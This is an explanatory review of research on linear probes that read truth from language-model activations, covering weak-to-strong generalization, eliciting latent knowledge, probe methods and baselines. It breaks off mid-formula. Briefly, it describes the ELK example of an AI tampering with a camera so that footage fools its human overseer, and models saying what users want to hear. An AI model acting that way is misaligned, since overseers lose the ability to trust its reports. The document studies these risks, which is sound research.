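# Linear separability of true and false answers in language models, and whether a probe trained on weak labels can recover the truth

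## The question and the ideas it rests on

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a neural network's internal state as input and leaves the network unchanged. Researchers use probes to test whether a language model separates true statements from false ones internally, and whether a probe can find that separation when some of its training labels are wrong. For example, suppose a supervisor answers 10,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 80% of them right, while a language model that has read far more than the supervisor has might in principle answer 95% correctly. A probe trained on the model's internal state, with the supervisor's answers as labels, may learn to separate true from false and so correct many of the supervisor's 2,000 mistakes, or it may learn to reproduce the supervisor's answers, mistakes included. A probe that separated true from false perfectly would disagree with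 20% of its training labels, so it would fit them less well than a perfect copy of the supervisor would.

Much of the vocabulary for this situation comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023). The less capable party is the weak supervisor, its partly wrong answers are the weak labels, and the more capable model is the strong model. The strong model has already been through pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. In the paper's experiments, the weak supervisor is a smaller language model instead of a person. This makes the experiments fast and cheap but less realistic, since small models may make different mistakes than people do. The disagreement cases are the 2,000 questions on which the supervisor's label differs from the truth. On all the others, a probe that follows the truth and one that copies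 the supervisor give the same answer.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gave the general problem its name. Its example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault by searching for sequences of actions that it predicts will lead to camera footage that looks good to a human. Some of those sequences protect the diamond, while others swap it for a fake or tamper with the camera. A model that accurately predicts the footage from a tampered camera must represent the tampering in some form, so it has information that the human lacks. The task is to train a "reporter", an extra output attached to the prediction model, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, even though humans can supply reliable training answers only for simple scenarios. ARC considered the core difficulty to be mapping between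 an AI's model of the world and a human's, and its main worry was a reporter that predicts what a human would answer. ARC wanted a method that works even in the worst case. Work on probes mostly addresses the easier question of what happens in existing models.

### Activations and linear probes

A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector for every token, usually a list of several thousand numbers. These vectors are the activations. A linear probe takes one of them, *h*, often from the last token of a question with its proposed answer. It multiplies each number by a learned weight, then adds up the results and a constant:

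score = *w* · *h* + *b*

A positive score counts as "true" and a negative one as "false". The weights *w* define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe divides that space with a flat boundary perpendicular to that direction. If true and false statements fall on opposite sides of the boundary, they are linearly separable. A direction along which they differ is called a truth direction. Logistic regression, the usual way to fit a probe, turns the score into a probability and adjusts *w* and *b* so that the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible.

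Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed probes as a general tool and compared them to thermometers. They worked with image classifiers. In one 50-layer network, the error of a probe that had to name the object in a picture fell from 99% at the input to 31% near the end. A layer cannot add information about the picture that the previous layer lacked, but it can put the information in a form that a linear probe can use more easily. They illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and a printout of raw computer code. The printout contains more information, but only the photograph would warn a person of the danger in time. "Linearly encoded" therefore describes how easily one can read something off. As *Excess Separability* (2026) points out, a probe's failure shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at the place where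 the researcher looked. It might still be possible to decode the property from another layer or with a more complex classifier.

A linear probe can fit its training data perfectly even when the labels are random. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can split 4,000 points in any way, barring coincidences in their arrangement. Linear separability is therefore best treated as a matter of degree, measured by the probe's accuracy on cases outside its training data. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, added a further test. They trained the same kind of probe on random labels, which it can learn only by memorising, and defined selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random labels. In labelling parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than multilayer probes of similar accuracy. Belinkov (2021), in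 *Probing Classifiers*, cautions that this control suits properties of single words and that its extension to whole sentences is unclear, which matters here because truth is a property of sentences.

Belinkov also stresses that a probe can find information the model never uses. This is less of a problem for someone who only wants correct answers, because a direction the model does not use is still useful if it continues to separate true answers from false ones on new questions.

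The choice of linear probes has some theoretical support. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, proved that, under standard assumptions, two models with identical outputs have final-layer activations that differ only by a linear change of coordinates and a shift. After such a change, every linear probe has an exact linear counterpart, so its success does not depend on which of these coordinates the model happens to use. But the same argument applies to quadratic probes, which beat linear probes by a wide margin on one grammatical agreement task.

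### Why train a probe and not the whole model

An alternative to training a probe is fine-tuning, which continues training the model itself on the weak labels and can change billions of weights. A probe on a layer 4,096 numbers wide has 4,097 numbers to adjust, and the activations stay fixed. It can only combine features that pretraining left there, so it cannot build a new feature that detects the supervisor's habits, and mistakes that match no combination of existing features are hard for it to learn. Burns and colleagues make the related point that where a linear probe comes close to the best solution, the search for the right generalisation covers a much smaller space. The same restriction prevents a probe from building a truth feature where none exists. In Burns and colleagues' tests, probes trained on correct labels averaged 72% accuracy, compared with 82% for fine-tuning.

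In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) directly measured how much pretraining contributes. They took hundreds of snapshots from the pretraining of two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo, and trained them on weak labels. Early snapshots did not surpass their supervisors. Later ones did, after a fairly abrupt transition, and their success correlated with how linearly they encoded high-level concepts. This correlation does not show that linear encoding caused the success, since both could rise with general ability. Yao and colleagues also propose a mechanism in a simplified mathematical setting, where the learner has to find a single direction for a concept that is hard to learn from scratch. The learner makes no real progress from a random start, even with correct labels. If it starts close enough to the true direction, weak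 labels move it closer until the supervisor's bias stops the improvement.

### Two ways of scoring

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen true case scores above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Unlike accuracy, it does not depend on where one puts the cut-off between "true" and "false". If three true statements score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.5 and 0.2, the true statement scores higher in five of the six possible true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) notes that when a probe scores a model's answers to many different questions at once, it can do well just by detecting hard questions, on which any answer is likelier to be wrong. Comparing a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question prevents this.

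The other measure, performance gap recovered (PGR), shows how far a method has moved from the weak supervisor towards the strong model's full ability:

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Here "weak" is the supervisor's performance, "student" is the performance of the probe or model trained on weak labels, and "ceiling" is the performance of the same strong model trained on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 70%, the student 78% and the ceiling 82%, the student recovers 8 of the 12 points between supervisor and ceiling, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is about 0.67. The PGR is zero if the student only matches its supervisor and negative if it does worse.

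PGR does not show how many of the supervisor's mistakes the student corrected. In this example, the student answers 80 more of 1,000 questions correctly than its supervisor does. It may have corrected 80 mistakes and introduced none, or corrected 200 and introduced 120. PGR also depends on the choice of ceiling. For a probe, the ceiling can be the fine-tuned strong model or a ground-truth probe, which is trained on correct labels. The ground-truth probe is the fairer standard for what a linear method could achieve, and usually the lower one. PGR means little when the ceiling and floor are close. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) computes PGR from AUROC. On a dataset about capital cities, its floor was 0.89 and its ceiling 0.93, and the methods it compared had PGRs between −8.43 and −0.93.

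A high PGR is also specific to the models and data that produced it. In Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* (April 2026), two human researchers reached a PGR of 0.23 with a pair of small Qwen models, and Claude agents then reached 0.97. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the gains vanished in production.

### Four things called truth

Writers on this subject use "truth" for at least four things: the fact, which in an experiment means the answer key; the model's own best estimate, meaning the answer its internal state supports; the model's output; and what some person believes, such as the weak supervisor, whose beliefs are the source of the labels. All four usually agree on easy questions, but they can differ on others, such as whether humans use only a tenth of their brains. The correct answer is no. The supervisor may believe it is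 yes, and a model whose internal state favours no may still answer yes because its training rewarded agreement with users. Burns and colleagues call a model honest if its output matches what it believes, and truthful if its output matches the fact.

A probe reads the model's internal state, so it can normally recover at most the model's best estimate of the truth. If the model learned something false in pretraining, or did not learn the answer at all, training the probe on correct labels will not help much.

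Evidence is mixed on whether a model's best estimate and its output really differ. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) pair correct answers with incorrect ones and measure a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. They scored candidate answers to about 1,700 questions with a linear probe on the model's activations and, separately, with probabilities taken from its output. The probe ranked answers better in all three models in the main study, with an average relative gain of 40%, but the gain was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect candidate even though the model had failed to produce it in 1,000 attempts.

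Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, attribute less of the probe's advantage to hidden knowledge. Their smallest model answered YES to all 1,200 logical conclusions it had to judge, half of which were valid. A probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, but the difference between the model's own output scores for YES and NO already reached 0.89. Moving the cut-off on that difference raised accuracy from 50% to 81% without using the activations. In the largest model they tested, the probe's advantage over the output scores shrank to 0.008. A badly placed cut-off cannot explain the result of Gekhman and colleagues, who also compared rankings, which do not depend on a cut-off. Villuri and colleagues' second objection is more relevant to that result. They found that when a model writes its answers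 freely, ten surface features of the answer text predict correctness at least as well as probes do.

Asking the model directly can also work well. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), a single probability stated by the model had over 90% of the predictive power of a belief inferred from many responses, though only for the most capable models. A claim that a model has hidden knowledge should therefore require a probe that beats the model's own output scores, not just its final answer.

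### Three conditions

A probe trained on weak labels recovers the correct answer only if three things hold:

1. The strong model's activations encode the correct answer linearly.
2. The weak labels pick out that direction over its rivals.
3. The direction still tracks the truth on questions that the supervisor cannot answer.

A probe can recover the truth only if the truth is linearly encoded, because the probe's score is *w* · *h* + *b*. If no choice of *w* and *b* separates true from false on new questions, then no labels, even correct ones, will produce a probe that does. A researcher who has correct answers can test for linear encoding by training a ground-truth probe.

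Passing that test does not guarantee that a probe trained on weak labels will recover the truth, because activations contain many directions at once. Suppose that one is a perfect truth direction and another is a belief direction, which tracks what the supervisor holds to be true. In the opening example, the truth direction fits 80% of the labels and the belief direction fits all of them. A ground-truth probe would score perfectly, but training on the weak labels would favour the belief direction because it fits them better. If the activations contained neither the belief direction nor anything else that predicts the supervisor's mistakes, the truth direction would be the best fit available. The outcome therefore depends on the mistakes and the rival features as well as on how the model encodes truth. It also depends on salience, or how prominent each feature is in the activations, because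 a learner with limited data tends to find prominent features first.

Mallen and colleagues built this kind of ambiguity into their experiments. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the name Alice appears in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when the name is Bob. In the addition task, a model given Bob's name accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. A probe trained on Alice's prompts might learn the correct answer or what the model is about to output. These are the same on Alice's prompts, so the probe must be tested on Bob's prompts to find out which one it learned.

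Even a direction that tracks truth on the training questions can fail on others. The probe is trained on questions the supervisor can label but is needed for questions the supervisor can't. Error-free labels would not solve this, because two directions that agree on every training question fit the labels equally well, even if they disagree elsewhere. For example, a direction for "sounds like a textbook" might track truth across school science but fail on fluent, false claims about new research. Mallen and colleagues test two such shifts between training and testing, one from easy questions to hard ones and one from prompts where the model's output is truthful (Alice's) to prompts where it is not (Bob's). Their most demanding test combines the two by training the probe on Alice's easiest quarter of the questions and testing it on Bob's hardest quarter.

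## Measuring whether true and false answers are linearly separable

Training a ground-truth probe on some statements and scoring it on others shows how well a model's activations separate true from false. Most of the effort goes into making sure the probe can't score well by using a feature other than truth, such as a word that appears mainly in true statements.

### The measuring procedure

Half of the statements should be true and half false, and the wording should not reveal which are true. For *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) wrote one true and one false statement about which country each large city is in. They chose the false country at random, giving each country a probability equal to its share of the true statements. Otherwise China, which has many large cities, would have appeared mostly in true statements, and a probe could have scored well by detecting the word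 "China". They joined other statements in pairs with "and". Each statement in a pair was true with a probability of about 71%, so both were true about half the time.

If the statements are a model's own answers, they have to be graded as true or false. In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared three automatic ways of grading answers to train probes. Labels from a language model acting as judge produced better probes than labels from the other two methods, which score the answer's text against a reference.

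The next choice is which token's activations to read. A language model processes text from left to right, so only the tokens at the end of a statement can reflect all of it. Marks and Tegmark narrowed the choice with a method called patching. They gave Meta's open model LLaMA-2-13B the false statement that Chicago is in Canada and asked whether it was true or false. They then replaced one activation at a time with the matching activation from a run in which the city was Toronto, and measured how far the output moved from FALSE towards TRUE. Replacements had a large effect at the city's name, at the end of the statement (its last word and full stop), and at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. They read their activations from the full stop. When they used the last word instead, the largest differences sometimes came from the word itself, with true and false statements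 about China in one cluster.

The last token may be a poor place to probe a longer answer, because the answer itself may be many words back. In *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) probed the tokens that contain the exact answer and detected errors better than existing methods. The choice of layer also matters. Researchers should choose it using questions outside the final test, because picking the best of 40 layers on the test itself inflates the score.

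There are three common ways to fit the probe. Logistic regression turns the score into a probability,

P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w* · *h* + *b*))

and adjusts *w* and *b* to minimise the sum of −log P(correct label) over the training statements. Difference of means needs no such search. It takes the average activation of the true statements, μ₊, and of the false ones, μ₋, and uses the arrow from one to the other:

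*w* = μ₊ − μ₋

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) corrects this arrow for the way activations vary within each class:

*w* = C⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

Here C is the covariance matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of numbers in the activation varies together after the class averages are subtracted. Marks and Tegmark proved that logistic regression finds the same direction as LDA if both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance and data is unlimited.

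To illustrate the correction, suppose an activation has only two numbers. True statements average (1, 0) and false ones (−1, 0). Within each class, each number has a standard deviation of 1, and the two have a correlation of 0.8. Difference of means ignores the second number and reaches 84% accuracy. LDA finds a direction proportional to (1, −0.8). The second number carries no information about truth by itself, but it is correlated with the noise in the first, so subtracting 0.8 times the second number removes much of that noise and raises accuracy to 95%. On new questions where the two numbers are no longer correlated, the subtraction only adds noise, and LDA drops to 78% while difference of means stays at 84%. For this reason, Marks and Tegmark used the corrected version only when testing on the dataset they had trained on.

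The result of a difference of means also depends on which activations are subtracted. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions on ARC-Challenge, a set of four-option science questions. The first subtracted the activation for a question with no answer from the activation for the same question with its correct answer. The resulting direction mostly tracked whether any answer was present, and its accuracy at picking the right option on Google's Gemma-2-2B was 27.6%, barely above chance. Subtracting the average activation for the wrong answers instead raised accuracy to 66.5%.

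Srey and colleagues compared probe designs across seven datasets and found that linear probes improved only modestly with more than 128 to 256 labelled examples. In their tests on one model, more complex probes added little when given raw activations, and they generally did worse on datasets they had not been trained on.

When each subject appears in two statements, the usual random split may put "Paris is in France" in the training set and "Paris is in Japan" in the test set. Keeping all statements about a subject in the same set avoids this problem.

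### Baselines

A score means little without a baseline. One baseline is the accuracy of directions drawn at random. On 200 balanced test statements, chance alone will spread these accuracies over roughly 43% to 57%, and more widely if truth happens to correlate with a feature that dominates the activations. Hewitt and Liang's random labels, described earlier, instead measure how much a probe can memorise.

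Surface features are usually the more demanding baseline. A researcher trains a classifier on features visible in the text, such as its topic or length, and checks how much the activations add. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), the activations added about 3 percentage points or less to the best such baseline for predicting whether an answer was correct. Question category accounted for much of the predictable variation, since answer accuracy ranged from 62% in the easiest category to 20% in the hardest. On obscure questions, the probe was 2.5 points worse than the baseline. None of the differences between the probe and the baseline was clearly larger than the noise.

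*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) gives an even stronger example. In one of its two tasks, correctness depended on whether an identifier existed in a fixed knowledge base. For Alibaba's Qwen model, the identifier alone predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.98. A probe that scored equally well on that task might have learned only which identifiers go with errors, and nothing else about truth.

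### The evidence from simple statements

*The Geometry of Truth* is the founding result on linear separability because Marks and Tegmark built their data to exclude such shortcuts and tested the probes in several independent ways. Their datasets contain 1,496 statements about cities, 354 about the meaning of Spanish words, and 1,980 each of the form "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y". They added negated versions of the city and Spanish statements, and pairs of city statements joined by "and" or "or". These statements are simple enough that the models can very likely judge them correctly. For harder tests, they used three messier datasets from other researchers, with up to 31,960 statements. The final version of the paper covers LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

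Marks and Tegmark first plotted the models' representations using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, without using any labels. In the 13B and 70B models, the two leading directions visibly separated true from false statements in the curated datasets. This is stronger evidence than a successful probe, because a probe searches thousands of dimensions for a boundary that fits its labels. But the result also depends on the datasets, in which they had deliberately kept everything except truth nearly constant.

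The directions that separated true from false statements often lined up across datasets, but not always. The directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements were opposite in the 13B model but the same in the 70B model. The 7B model grouped these statements by surface features such as the presence of the word "eighty". In the 13B model, the directions for city statements and their negations were opposite in an early layer, at right angles some layers later, and the same in still later layers.

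In the first version of the paper, Marks and Tegmark considered three explanations. The model might have no truth direction, only features that happen to correlate with truth within one dataset, such as the size of numbers. It might have a separate truth direction for each kind of statement. Or it might have a general truth direction alongside narrower features that correlate with truth in one dataset and with falsehood in another. They favoured the third explanation. "Close association" would be one of these narrower features. Beijing and China are closely associated, and this association correlates with truth in statements like "Beijing is in China" but with falsehood in statements like "Beijing is not in China". If this explanation is right, training a probe on statements together with their opposites should cancel the narrower feature and improve the probe.

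Adding negated city statements improved the probe partly because it had then seen the word "not", which helped on negated Spanish statements. But adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" ones also improved performance on datasets unrelated to comparing numbers. In the 13B and 70B models, probes trained only on number comparisons classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly with every fitting method Marks and Tegmark used. A statement like "sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" has no obvious surface feature in common with a mistranslated Spanish noun.

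### True text and likely text

A language model learns to predict text, so its activations might separate likely text from unlikely text rather than true from false. In the city statements, true statements also tended to be the likely ones, with a correlation of 0.85 between a statement's truth and the log probability that the 70B model assigned to it. For negated city statements, the correlation was −0.63. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the model assigns "France" the highest probability of any country, which makes the statement false.

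Marks and Tegmark tested whether models encode truth separately from the likelihood of text. They took 10,000 passages of ordinary text that ended in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely, and trained probes to tell these apart. These probes separated true from false statements well on some datasets, including the Spanish translations, where likelihood and truth had a correlation of 0.95. They did worse than chance where likelihood and truth were negatively correlated. So the models encode something about truth beyond the likelihood of the text.

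### Changing the activations

Marks and Tegmark then tested whether the model uses the directions that the probes found. They showed a model two labelled Spanish translations and a third for it to label TRUE or FALSE. While the model read the third, they added the probe's direction to its activations if the translation was false, or subtracted it if the translation was true. With D as the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE), they measured the effect on false statements as

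effect = (D after the change − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

An effect of 0 means nothing changed, and an effect of 1 means the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones. The formula for true statements is the same with true and false swapped.

| Probe trained on | Fitted by | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
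|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

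A direction learned from statements about cities therefore changed whether the model labeled statements about Spanish vocabulary true or false. The largest effect in the first version was on the older LLaMA-13B, where true statements went from an average of 77% TRUE to 92% FALSE. In the 13B model, difference of means and logistic regression classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but difference of means had a much larger effect, so two probes can have the same accuracy and quite different directions.

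In the last row of the table, the difference-of-means direction for likely text moved the 13B model's verdicts by more than half of the full distance, even though it classifies truth poorly. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this is because likelihood and truth almost coincide in the Spanish translations, but they list it as an open question. Repeating the experiment on negated statements, where likelihood and truth diverge, would be a cleaner test.

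The curated statements are all uncontroversial, so "true" and "commonly believed" give the same labels. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their experiments can't distinguish the two, which is a larger limitation for anyone who hopes to correct a supervisor. The experiments do show that some direction close to truth exists and that models use it.

### Why training might produce a truth direction

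Next-token prediction doesn't explicitly train a model to mark statements as true or false. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai et al., 2025) proposes that models learn to do so because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to later claim that the Earth is flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can therefore predict the second one better.

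They have little direct evidence from real text. In a corpus of 2,913 news articles, annotators marked 2.1% of event mentions as certainly false, and two mentions from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance. But a "certainly false" label means that the article presents the event as not having happened, not that its author got something wrong.

The more convincing part uses a small synthetic dataset, in which each training example consists of a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute. With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model can predict the second attribute better if it uses the first pair to infer whether the example is truthful. With many possible attributes, the average reduction in prediction loss equals the entropy of ρ, which is 1 bit when half of the examples are truthful and 0.08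 bits when 99% are.

Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on such data with ρ at 0.99. It memorised the correct attributes within about 1,000 batches. A linear truth encoding appeared quite abruptly after about 7,500 batches. Around the same time, the model became less confident in the correct attribute when the first pair was false.

The model learns to represent a subject and its correct attribute as vectors that point in roughly opposite directions, so their average is close to zero. The average of a subject and a wrong attribute is a longer vector that could point almost anywhere. True examples therefore sit in the middle with false ones around them, and no flat boundary can separate the two. Normalisation, a standard step that rescales every activation to a fixed length, then makes them linearly separable.

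For example, suppose every activation has a 1 in its first position, with true examples at (1, 0) and false ones at (1, 3) or (1, −3). No straight line puts the true point on one side and both false points on the other. Normalising each point to length 1 leaves the true point at (1, 0) and moves the false ones to about (0.32, 0.95) and (0.32, −0.95). Any cut-off between 0.32 and 1 on the first coordinate now separates true from false. In the trained model, too, a linear probe succeeded only after normalisation. Before normalisation, it did no better than always guessing the more common class.

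Ravfogel and colleagues trained small transformers with 2, 5 and 9 layers on English sentences arranged to follow the hypothesis, using one type of fact at a time. These models went through the same two phases. In Meta's Llama-3-8B, which they tested without training, the correct ending of a statement was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding the difference-of-means truth direction to the activations tended to raise that probability again. This fits the hypothesis, although a model could also respond to false context for other reasons. Ravfogel and colleagues present their account as one possible mechanism and don't expect large models to have the same circuit.

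In this account, the "true" attribute is the one that appears most often with the subject during training. If most texts repeated a misconception, the same process would put the misconception on the true side of the boundary. The resulting direction tracks what most of the training text agrees on, which matches the facts only where most writers are right.

### Whether a probe adds anything to the model's own answer

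A probe that separates true from false may only repeat what the model would say if asked. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared the probe's answers with the model's own on yes-or-no questions from web searches (BoolQ), science exam questions (SciQ) and factual claims written by crowdworkers (CREAK). It used two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, and also tested a weighted average of the probe's probabilities and the model's own. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

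| Dataset and model | Model asked directly | Linear probe | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, GPT2-XL | 61.8 | 62.9 | no gain |
| BoolQ, GPT-J | 61.8 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| SciQ, GPT2-XL | 76.1 | 78.8 | 79.7 |
| SciQ, GPT-J | 84.1 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| CREAK, GPT2-XL | 51.1 | 63.5 | no gain |
| CREAK, GPT-J | 50.4 | 71.0 | 71.3 |

The probe did better than the model in every comparison, but the details don't suggest that the model knows the truth and withholds it. If it did, there should be many questions on which the probe is confidently right and the model confidently wrong. Liu and colleagues found a significant number of these only in CREAK, where the probe also made many errors. More often, either the probe or the model was unsure. The probe was also better calibrated. When it was 70% confident, it was right about 70% of the time, whereas the model was often overconfident. On BoolQ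 and SciQ, the model was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse.

The large gap on CREAK probably comes from weak prompting and the probe's labelled training data. The models scored about 50% on claims that are either true or false, which is what guessing gives. Liu and colleagues used only one prompt template and think better ones probably exist, especially for CREAK. The probe was also trained on thousands of labelled examples, while the models were given none. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, it scored 6.9 points higher than the probe on SciQ and 4.0 higher on CREAK, but 1.7 lower on BoolQ.

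Gekhman and colleagues, who found the 40% average advantage for probes reported above, designed their study to avoid several of these problems. They say a model has hidden knowledge only if a score based on its internal state ranks answers better than every score based on its output. They tested three output scores: the probability of the answer's text, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model answers "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. They also compared answers only within a question, so detecting which questions were hard could not improve a probe's results.

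The answers to the questions were unusually hard to guess. The questions asked who someone's spouse was, who wrote a book, who manufactured a product and which record label an artist belonged to. For 56% of them, all 1,000 answers sampled from the model were wrong. Such facts may have appeared only a few times in the training data, which might be enough for a model to rank the right name above the wrong ones but not enough for it to produce that name. Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy by 12% relative to the model's default answer, so the probe's advantage had some practical value.

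The comparison between the probe and the output scores is still uneven in one way, because only the probe was trained, on graded answers about the same four relations. The probe can't have learned the test facts from those answers, but it may have learned what this model's wrong answers about record labels tend to look like.

*Correctness Is a Direction* reports much larger gains, but over a much weaker output baseline. Armstrong and colleagues used five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and computed each direction from only 50 questions. On ARC-Challenge, the direction beat the model's output by 9.7 to 32 points. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the direction scored 80.4% for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 28.7% for the output. The output baseline scores each answer by the length-adjusted probability of its text after the question, without showing the model the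 options side by side or asking it whether an answer is right. A misconception is often the most probable continuation, so this baseline does especially badly on TruthfulQA, which may account for a good part of the 52-point gain.

Other results in the same paper also suggest caution. The gain on TruthfulQA shrank to between 5 and 13 points in the three smaller models when the direction was learned from ARC-Challenge. The direction also gave no benefit when the researchers used it to choose among five answers a model had written to each trivia question. Accuracy went from 36.0% to 35.3%, although picking a correct answer whenever there was one would have reached 46.7%. The researchers attribute this to the different format of the written answers.

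Studies that make fuller use of the output tend to find only small gains from adding activations. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* first builds the best predictor it can from the output and then adds the activations. This raised the AUROC on multiple-choice questions by 0.03 for Qwen and 0.06 for Llama, and on the task with identifiers by less than 0.005 for both. The gains were statistically reliable, so the activations did contain some extra information. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues asked whether the extra information is private to the model. They trained probes to predict from a question whether a model would answer it correctly, using either that model's activations or another model's. On standard evaluation the two kinds of probe did about equally well, perhaps because models mostly get the same questions right.

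*Revealing economic facts* (2025), however, found that a linear model fitted to activations with a few dozen labelled examples often estimated economic statistics more accurately than the language model's written answer did. This held for models from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and especially for less common statistics. A model may have partial information about these quantities but express it badly, as with the obscure facts in Gekhman and colleagues' study.

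These results disagree less than the papers' titles suggest. The probe's advantage is large when the prompt is poor or the output score measures something other than belief in the answer, and it shrinks when researchers prompt the model well and adjust the cut-off, as Villuri and colleagues also found. A modest advantage seems to remain for obscure facts. Recovering the truth from weak labels requires only a truth direction that the labels can pick out, not hidden knowledge. But where a model answers well when asked, a probe has to do better than asking. The case for a probe is stronger when there is reason to distrust the answer, for example because training has rewarded the model for agreeing with its supervisor.

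### Reading a ground-truth probe's score

If a probe trained on ground-truth labels classifies 95% of new statements correctly, works on unrelated topics, and does much better than surface baselines, the model very likely encodes something close to truth at that layer. A probe trained on weak labels could then also reach high accuracy. However, the result doesn't distinguish truth from common belief unless the test includes questions that most people get wrong.

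A score of 80% is harder to interpret. The model may not have learned all of the answers. If it has learned 60% of them, and its activations separate those perfectly and contain nothing about the rest, the best possible probe will get that 60% right plus, by chance, half of the remaining 40%, for a total of 80%. But the same score could come from too few labels, a badly chosen token or errors in the answer key. Comparing the probe's accuracy with the model's own accuracy under a good prompt helps distinguish these explanations. If the model also scores 80%, missing knowledge is the likelier explanation, and if it scores 95%, the probe is missing something.

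Some false answers may also resemble true ones internally. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge rather than whether its answer is true. They found one class of false answers whose activations largely overlapped with those of factual answers, and another that formed distinct clusters and was easy to detect. A probe with a middling average score can therefore catch nearly all of one kind of mistake and almost none of another.

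A score near 50% shows only that linear probes fail at that layer and token. The model may still know the answer. For example, a dataset might contain statements that place a city in either Europe or Asia. At some layer, one number might be +1 if the city is in Europe and −1 if it is in Asia, and a second number might encode the continent named in the statement the same way. The statement is true when the signs match. No flat boundary can classify more than three of the four combinations correctly, even though the two numbers together determine the answer. A later layer may compute whether the signs match, and a linear probe would succeed there. Marks and Tegmark saw something like this in LLaMA-2-13B, where the separation appeared in later layers for statements joined by "and" than for simple ones.

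Liu and colleagues' weighted averages also suggest that a linear probe can miss information the model has. If averaging in the model's own answers improves on the probe alone, the model had information that the probe missed. Fine-tuned models outperformed probes in Burns and colleagues' tests, which is consistent with this. Before concluding from a low probe score that a model lacks some information, a researcher should at least check the model's own answers, and then try probing other layers and tokens.

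## How far one truth direction holds across kinds of question

A probe that correctly classifies 95% of new statements from its own dataset may fail on another dataset, because a feature other than truth may fit the same labels. In simple statements about which country a city is in, one such feature is whether the city and country belong together. Adding the word "not" separates this feature from truth, because "Paris is not in France" is false even though Paris and France belong together.

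### Negated statements

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann reproduced an earlier method for classifying statements as true or false from a model's activations. They trained the classifier on affirmative statements and tested it on statements with "not" inserted. Accuracy fell by roughly 20%, according to *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025). Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the classifier had found a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not beyond it.

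Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure with two directions instead of one. They approximate the activation of a statement as

activation ≈ μ + τ *t*_G + τ*p* *t*_P

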